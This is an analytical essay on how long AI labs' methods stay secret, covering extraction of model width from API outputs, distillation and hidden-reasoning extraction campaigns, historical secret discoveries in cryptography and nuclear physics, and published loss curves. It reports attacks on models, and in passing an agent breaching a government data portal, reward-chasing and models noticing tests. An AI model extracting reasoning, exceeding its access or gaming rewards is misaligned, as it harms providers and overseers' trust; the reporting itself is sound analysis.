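A model's speed gives a rough idea of its size. To generate a token, the hardware has to read from memory every parameter the model uses for that token. A machine with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model uses 200 billion parameters per token, at one byte each, reading them takes about 7.5 milliseconds, so a single user can't receive more than about 134 tokens a second. A measured speed of 300 tokens a second would suggest that the model uses fewer than 90 billion parameters per token, unless the company has spread the model over more chips or used a small model to predict several tokens ahead for the large one to check. Price is an even weaker clue, because it includes an unknown profit or loss.

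A model's outputs can reveal some of its dimensions exactly. The last step in a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, by a fixed table to give every possible token a score. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h patterns, and an outsider who collects enough sets can count the patterns with standard algebra. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to find, for less than $20, that two older OpenAI models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the method.

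The width is one setting among hundreds, and it doesn't show how a company trained the model. An outsider may notice that a product has suddenly become faster or better at maths. That is a reason to look for a new method, but many methods could have the same effect.

### Distillation copies behaviour, not methods

In distillation, a developer transfers abilities from one model to another by training the second to produce outputs similar to the first's. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training six smaller models, built by Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME maths exam. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent.

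The distilled model kept Alibaba's architecture, and the examples contained nothing about DeepSeek's architecture or the rule it used to score R1's attempts. A company with only those 800,000 examples could have built a good reasoning model without learning how DeepSeek made R1. It would then have to wait for a better model to copy, while a company that knew the method could apply it to its own next model.

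Distillation works better for the lab that owns the original model. In the final stage of DeepSeek-V4's training, the combined model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialist models' probabilities for every possible next token. A customer of a closed lab normally sees only the output text, without these probabilities.

The written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the steps as well as the answer. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions, along with reasoning openly displayed by a Google model. The trained model beat o1-preview at competition maths.

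American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, citing internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Some requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Just Security reported that the largest alleged campaign, by MiniMax, involved over 13 million exchanges, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, ASIS International reported.

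### The campaign to extract hidden reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning partly to prevent this kind of copying. They send the reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form so that they don't have to store it. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from all three companies' models. The companies had fixed the flaw by then.

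On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort that began in early July to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

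OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but wasn't sure all the activity was connected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security. The attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Earlier in September, Anthropic had alleged that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and recovered Claude's reasoning by a comparable method.

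Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. The July campaign can't have contributed much to that model, which came out the same month, though this doesn't rule out earlier distillation. Even 16,000 requests could help train a later model if a good share of them succeeded, since Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples.

The labs have started to help each other against distillation. Anthropic confirmed some of its February attributions with other companies that had seen the same actors, and OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum. The law helps them less. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that ordinary outputs make poor trade secrets because anyone with an account can obtain them. It adds that the case would be different for full reasoning that a company keeps private, which the July operators were trying to obtain.

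### How far open-weight models trail

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months.

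DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives a similar estimate, putting the model about three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the gap may be widening. The most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

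Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on tests that their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

None of these figures measures how long secrets last. At the growth rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated, a closed lab with ten times as much compute would be about ten months ahead even without secret methods. The measured gap is usually shorter, so open labs may be making up for a shortage of compute in other ways.

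Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index. Less than six months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. At the pace Ho and colleagues found, ordinary progress in methods over that interval would account for a factor of about 1.6. MIRI's fastest estimate of catch-up would account for about 7. The rest of the difference could come from Moonshot's own discoveries, better data, distillation, training aimed at public tests, or an error in the GPT-5 figure.

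A four-month gap could therefore mean that closed labs have no important secrets, or that they have large ones that distillation partly offsets. Open developers keep secrets too. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it counted included a full data recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### What secrecy costs the lab

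The simplest precaution is to tell fewer people. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic shared each of its main efficiency gains only with staff who needed to know, so that very few people could leak them all. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, a secret known to 1,000 people is almost certain to get out that year, while one known to 20 has an 18 per cent chance.

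But the other 980 people can't improve the idea, spot a mistake in it or combine it with their own ideas. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. One insider told the newspaper that people had access to either everything or nothing. Google's transformer team had no such rule. Shazeer joined after overhearing people discuss the project, and his rewrite of the code proved crucial. If strict compartments had kept him out, the transformer might not have been good enough to be worth protecting.

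Contracts can delay departing staff from joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some employees in Britain under agreements that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year, with pay. Methods usually improve nearly threefold in a year, so much of what a researcher knows will be out of date by then. But the company has to pay skilled people who aren't working, and applicants may prefer an employer without such terms. California doesn't enforce such agreements, so labs there rely mainly on confidentiality clauses, which are hard to apply to what people remember.

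Labs also restrict access to the files themselves. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI keeps some of its technology on offline computers and blocks outside connections unless someone approves them. Such measures would make a theft like Ding's harder, but they also slow researchers who need to move code and data between systems. Keeping a model off the market protects it from distillation and measurement, but the lab gives up revenue and doesn't learn how the model performs for customers.

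Hiding a model's reasoning affects customers and outside researchers more than the lab's own staff, who can still read it. Customers lose the easiest way to see why the model made a mistake, and outside researchers can't study how it reaches its answers, so the lab has to find more of the model's faults itself.

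## Secret and repeated discoveries outside AI

The longest period of exclusivity in AI that outsiders have been able to measure is about 18 months. Cryptographers have kept discoveries secret for much longer, and in several cases we know when an institution made the discovery privately and when outsiders rediscovered it publicly. Nuclear physicists tried in 1939 to agree to withhold results from publication, but at first they failed.

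### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces had to deliver huge quantities of keys safely. James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, he recalls that he and his colleagues had "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible" as secure communication without a shared secret.

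He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the two callers would not need to share a secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares the idea to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices and keeps the only key. Anyone, including Alice, can snap one shut on a box and send it to him, and only he can unlock it.

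In January 1970 Ellis proved that a mathematical padlock was possible. His proof relied on impossibly large tables, and he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical version. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and reveals only their product N. To encrypt a number M, the sender computes

C = Mᴺ mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If P is 3 and Q is 5, then N is 15 and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient uses P and Q to work out two decoding powers, here 3 and 1. The remainder of 13³ after division by 5 is 2, and the remainder of 13¹ after division by 3 is 1. Only one number below 15 has both remainders, and it is 7. Anybody can split 15 into 3 and 5, but nobody is publicly known to have a practical way of splitting N when the primes are large enough.

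Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, then devised a way for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line. Both know a number x. One picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ, and the other picks b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, so both get xᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper can't easily work out this result because all the calculations use remainders after division by a large number.

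Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford knew nothing of this work, according to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) history. They proposed public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published Williamson's method that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997, so for the last two decades its secrecy protected only the fact that it had been first.

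### Why GCHQ made little use of it

Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ discovered the mathematics but never understood its significance, which lay in key exchange and digital signatures. He seems to be right only about signatures. Ellis had started from the problem of distributing keys, and he describes using Williamson's number as an ordinary key. But his account never mentions signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message. He notes that RSA uses the same process to encrypt and decrypt, the property that makes signatures possible, but values this only for simplifying the equipment.

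An army also needs the invention less than a bank or a shop does, because it can send keys by courier to people it already knows. Secrecy limited who could think of a use, since banks and shops didn't know the methods existed. But Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his account, so GCHQ may have used the methods more than outsiders know.

GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to a workable method, while public researchers took ten months after Diffie and Hellman's proposal. Many more people could work on the published problem, and they also had a few more years of progress in computing. One comparison can't separate these causes, but it is consistent with the view that secrecy slows down the organization that keeps the secret.

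### Differential cryptanalysis and the tables in DES

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, after a bank asked for a way to protect messages from cash machines. The US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds per block. Each round mixes part of the key into half of the block and passes the result through eight tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

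An attacker who follows one message through the cipher soon gets lost, because the unknown key enters at every round. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which flips a message bit wherever the key has a 1. For two inputs a and b and a key k,

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. The S-box then produces some output differences more often than others. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would produce each output difference twice. In the first S-box of DES, one input difference leads to the same output difference for eight of its 32 pairs. The attacker can choose pairs of messages, predict the most likely differences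 from round to round, and find pairs that match the prediction. Those pairs reveal bits of the key.

Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, used differential cryptanalysis to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. The full cipher resisted the method far better. Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). His team at IBM had known the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack".

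The team had written rules against it. No output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. If two inputs differed in a single bit, their outputs had to differ in at least two, so that small differences would spread to more S-boxes. A further rule targeted the most dangerous pattern, which involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. IBM got its probability down to 35/8192, or about 1 in 234. Over the 12 rounds that matter, the pattern has to hold six times, and the chance of that is

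(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴

Biham and Shamir's best attack needs about that many messages. Trying every key would take up to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ attempts, but an attacker can do that on their own machines. The differential attack requires the attacker to get the victim's machine to encrypt all the messages they have chosen, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

The government had published the complete tables, so anyone could look for these rules. In September 1976 a Stanford group that included Diffie and Hellman reported finding several of them in the S-boxes. But nobody outside knew what the rules were for, and many people suspected that they hid a trap door. IBM had kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The evidence was public for about 14 years before outsiders could interpret it.

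| Discovery | In secret | In public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with a product of primes | Cocks, November 1973 | RSA, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | at least 3 months |
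| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years |

The third delay was probably longer, because Ellis says that Williamson thought of the method long before writing it up. The length of the fourth depends on what counts as rediscovery. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on shortened DES without revealing how it worked.

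Neither institution stayed ahead on everything. GCHQ didn't anticipate public-key schemes based on the knapsack problem, though most of these turned out to be weak. Soon after Biham and Shamir's work, Mitsuru Matsui in Japan developed linear cryptanalysis, a stronger attack that IBM's rules only partly protected against.

### Fission and the attempt at silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Scientists in Germany and Scandinavia identified the fission of uranium in December 1938 and January 1939. In February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about keeping further results quiet. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

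In mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Two groups at Columbia University, one of them Szilard's, had just found the same thing and asked their journal to hold their papers. At the end of March Szilard's allies cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would submit papers as usual to establish who was first, but delay publication and share the manuscripts privately with each other. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan.

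Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, he needed credit to raise money, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to the plan. A mistaken press report had also led him to think Americans had already announced the result. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany had warned their governments about uranium, and Soviet physicists may have done the same.

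Szilard wanted Columbia to stay silent even if the French didn't, because "we could know his results and he would not know our results". Closed AI labs now have the same advantage over labs that publish.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he complied when the physicist in charge of the group asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

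That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised physicists that withheld papers would later be published with their original dates, so that they would not lose credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young scientists extra for keeping their work secret, which resembles what AI labs now offer researchers who can't publish.

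But foreign physicists could infer from the missing papers what the Americans were working on, though not what they had measured. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project, so Flerov's letter was not the government's only warning.

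### How often do people make the same discovery?

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of independent discovery, including calculus and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. If that were always true, secrecy could only briefly delay others from making the same discovery.

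Merton's hypothesis is hard to test. If only one person made a discovery, Merton could reply that others would have made it had they not heard the news. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that Merton did treat such cases as "forestalled multiples". Lists of multiple discoveries also depend on what counts as the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) disputes one of the standard examples, the conservation of energy.

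Even with large databases, it is hard to count independent discoveries. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had largely replaced an earlier work in later citations, and counted papers as multiples if they had replaced the same one. By this measure, breakthroughs often come in groups. But two papers can replace the same work without making the same discovery, or without being independent. In one of the study's examples, James Watson and Francis Crick proposed the double helix, and so did Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had already seen some of Franklin's data.

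*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classed 64 of 80 annotated papers from a Nobel Prize dataset as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those, the same authors had reported their findings in more than one paper. The other 34, or 43 per cent of the 80, involved independent discoverers.

Surveys of research in general find far fewer duplicates than studies of famous examples do. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these surveys and estimates that somebody else independently duplicates about 2 to 3 per cent of papers. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every finished protein model, the share is 2.9 per cent. If an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. If the annual chance is 10 per cent,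 that falls to 12 per cent.

The rate is higher for discoveries that people expect to be valuable. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that ideas are most at risk of going undiscovered when their importance becomes clear only after discovery. The transformer was arguably one of these ideas in 2017, whereas the value of a method for training reasoning models was clear once OpenAI had shown what its own reasoning models could do.

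Clancy also describes research communities that stopped communicating. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides cited each other's new work far less, and their topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. One American had asked colleagues at home about a problem for 20 years before finding that Soviet mathematicians had studied it extensively. If all AI labs stopped publishing, they might likewise make different discoveries instead of the same ones, and each secret could last longer than the cases from when labs published openly suggest.

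### Where AI labs differ from GCHQ and IBM

Few people outside governments studied ciphers in 1974, whereas thousands now work on language models, so AI labs have far more competitors. Suppose each rival has a 10 per cent chance per year of finding a given method. Rediscovery becomes more likely than not after about six and a half years with one rival, but after about 11 months with seven. This assumes that the rivals search independently, but real labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities. They may all overlook the same thing, so adding rivals speeds up rediscovery less than the calculation suggests.

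AI secrets also last less time because researchers regularly move between direct competitors. By contrast, a GCHQ employee who revealed classified work risked prosecution and had no rival employer to join. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson went without public credit for more than two decades, which few researchers at a private company would accept.

IBM is the closer commercial parallel. It used its secret knowledge to design DES, a product that anyone could examine, and the reason for the design stayed hidden for 16 years. But the method only made DES harder to break, so customers saw no new ability that would have prompted rivals to look for the method. An AI method that only cuts the cost of training would be just as hard to notice, unlike one that makes a model much better at mathematics.

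A discovery is easier to keep secret when repeating it requires expensive experiments. Cocks needed only number theory, and Biham and Shamir could test their attack on a PC. Fermi and Anderson's measurement required rare equipment and materials, and the Germans who tried to repeat it got the wrong answer. Many AI advances take few resources to invent but are expensive to test in a large model, and a rival that runs the test badly may also get the wrong answer and give up on a method that works.

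## What outsiders can see of progress inside a lab

Unlike IBM's attack on ciphers, a large jump in a language model's abilities is hard to overlook once people are paying to use the model. Until then, outsiders depend on what the lab announces, what its staff let slip and, since November 2026, a few measurements that labs used to guard closely. Outsiders can now track how fast OpenAI and Anthropic are improving their models, but they still can't tell which methods are responsible.

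### Models in use before the public heard of them

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 but did not announce it until April. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei, who wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public therefore learned of the model about two months after Anthropic had it, and got general access after about four. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that capability had advanced as much in two months as it previously had in more than eight.

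Other delays have ranged from a few weeks to more than a year.

| Model or method | Inside the lab | Disclosed to the public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's training for reasoning | first convincing results in mid-2023 | September 2024 | about 14 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | in hand by February 2026 | April 2026 | about 2 months |
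| Anthropic's "Model 2" | finished training in July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | finished training in August or September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | finished training in September or October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | up to 2 months |

The last three dates come from an inspection of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the code names, which Anthropic chose for METR's use. All three models were still unreleased when METR described them, so the public learned these dates sooner than it would have without the inspection.

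OpenAI's results in mathematics gave outsiders a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki writes that the company had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and that after an upgrade, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. He doesn't date the upgrade, so outsiders can't work out how long OpenAI had the ability before it published the results. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar reported that the main result had a computer-checked proof.

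Anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so a published proof shows that the capability exists, though not how the company trained the model. OpenAI chose to publish, but a lab that wanted to hide a similar jump in capability could have kept the solutions internal.

Accidents can reveal what a lab's systems can do without the lab's permission, though outsiders may not hear of them quickly. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. An incident like this shows one thing an agent did, and the agent may be capable of much more.

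A model is hardest to keep secret when the whole company uses it, because somebody is likely to talk. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated the unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. A lab could limit a model to a few dozen trusted researchers, but it would then lose most of the model's help with its own work.

### The loss figures that OpenAI published

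Most of Pachocki's essay is about log-perplexity, another name for loss. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. Labs typically treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to propose that labs agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

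The essay gives rounded values for the main steps. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) is a Chinese account of the figures both companies have published. It adds the values for GPT-4.5 and a model that OpenAI had not released in November.

| OpenAI base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
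| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is e raised to the power of minus the loss. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so a small rise per token, from 40 to 47 per cent, becomes a large one over a whole passage. Over 100 tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times as high as GPT-4 does.

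Pachocki links these levels to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 became very strong at cybersecurity and mathematics. He adds that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level. An outsider who saw only the number 0.76 would have known that a better model existed, but not that it could solve famous open problems.

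OpenAI's progress on this measure was uneven. thezvi, who writes an AI newsletter, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models.

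Some of the curve's shape may come from the measurement. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the curve. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-character passage is 225 and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If a newer tokenizer cuts it into 225 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the problem.

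Microsoft could compare its base model directly with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other labs can't make this kind of comparison unless they agree on a common test.

### Why a loss curve doesn't reveal the method

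OpenAI accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Rivals can see when OpenAI improved and by how much, and can infer that pretraining can still bring large gains. That news could be very valuable to a lab that had begun to doubt this, just as the announcement of o1-preview was valuable to rivals.

To find out whether a secret method was responsible, the rival would have to separate it from the effect of more compute. This requires knowing the floor E, the loss that remains however good the model is. Take a hypothetical case in which the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. A fall in total loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is then equivalent to multiplying compute by

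((0.91 − E)/(0.76 − E))^(1/0.05)

The factor is about 37 if E is zero and about 9,000 if E is 0.5. Pachocki says even OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own test.

The rival also needs to know how much compute OpenAI added, which the company doesn't disclose. If OpenAI had used 30 times as much, hardware would explain nearly all of the improvement in the first case, but in the second, better methods and data would have to explain a remaining factor of 300. The same published curve is therefore consistent with no important secret and with one as valuable as the transformer. Even someone who knew every number in the formula would learn only the size of the advance, not whether it came from a new architecture or a better way of filtering text.

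### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Ten days earlier, thezvi had thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December, when restrictions tied to its new stock-market listing were due to end.

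Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He objects mainly that it measures only the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve problems, write code and work as an assistant. 机器之心 gives the figures he used, including scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
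|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores span 22 points. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

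OpenAI's way of training models to reason is the best-documented secret breakthrough of recent years. Even if the company had published its loss every month from mid-2023 to September 2024, outsiders would have seen no sign of that breakthrough in the results for GPT-4o and o1. A lab could publish an accurate loss curve today and still be hiding an equally large advance in reinforcement learning.

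Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure, and he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Pachocki argues that new and unexpected abilities come chiefly from pretraining, and that a lab can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. A METR analysis of 24 November gives Kaplan some support. According to 机器之心, the analysis found that OpenAI's loss has fallen 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores.

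Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily make their pretraining loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, train on an additional objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. The finished product would be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. Hiding a jump in the AECI would be harder, because the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

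His third objection is about safety. If labs agreed to limit only pretraining, they would probably compensate with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, average misalignment was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

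### How far ahead the internal models are

Anthropic's charts also include three models it had not released. They may be the three that METR described in November, since the dates roughly fit. The next table compares each with a model Anthropic released in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different tests, so Anthropic's figures aren't comparable with those above.

| 2026 | Released model | Loss | AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI |
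|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The gap in loss stayed at about 0.01, but the gap in capability grew from 1.2 points to 6.9. Between June and November, Anthropic's best released models gained 9.5 points, or about 1.9 a month. At that pace, the internal model was three and a half months ahead of what customers could use. Anthropic held back Mythos for a similar period, four months.

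Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many had taken far less. Outsiders had guessed much higher. Forecasting AI Futures, in its analysis of Mythos Preview, speculated that the model had used about 10²⁷, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. If Mythos is among the models McCandlish meant, that estimate was more than ten times too high.

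Analysts had tended to attribute the jump to model size. Forecasting AI Futures cited leaked information about a new tier of Anthropic models, called Capybara, that was larger than the company's Opus models, and suggested that progress might slow again once compute returned to its usual trend. According to 机器之心, Kaplan instead says that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run.

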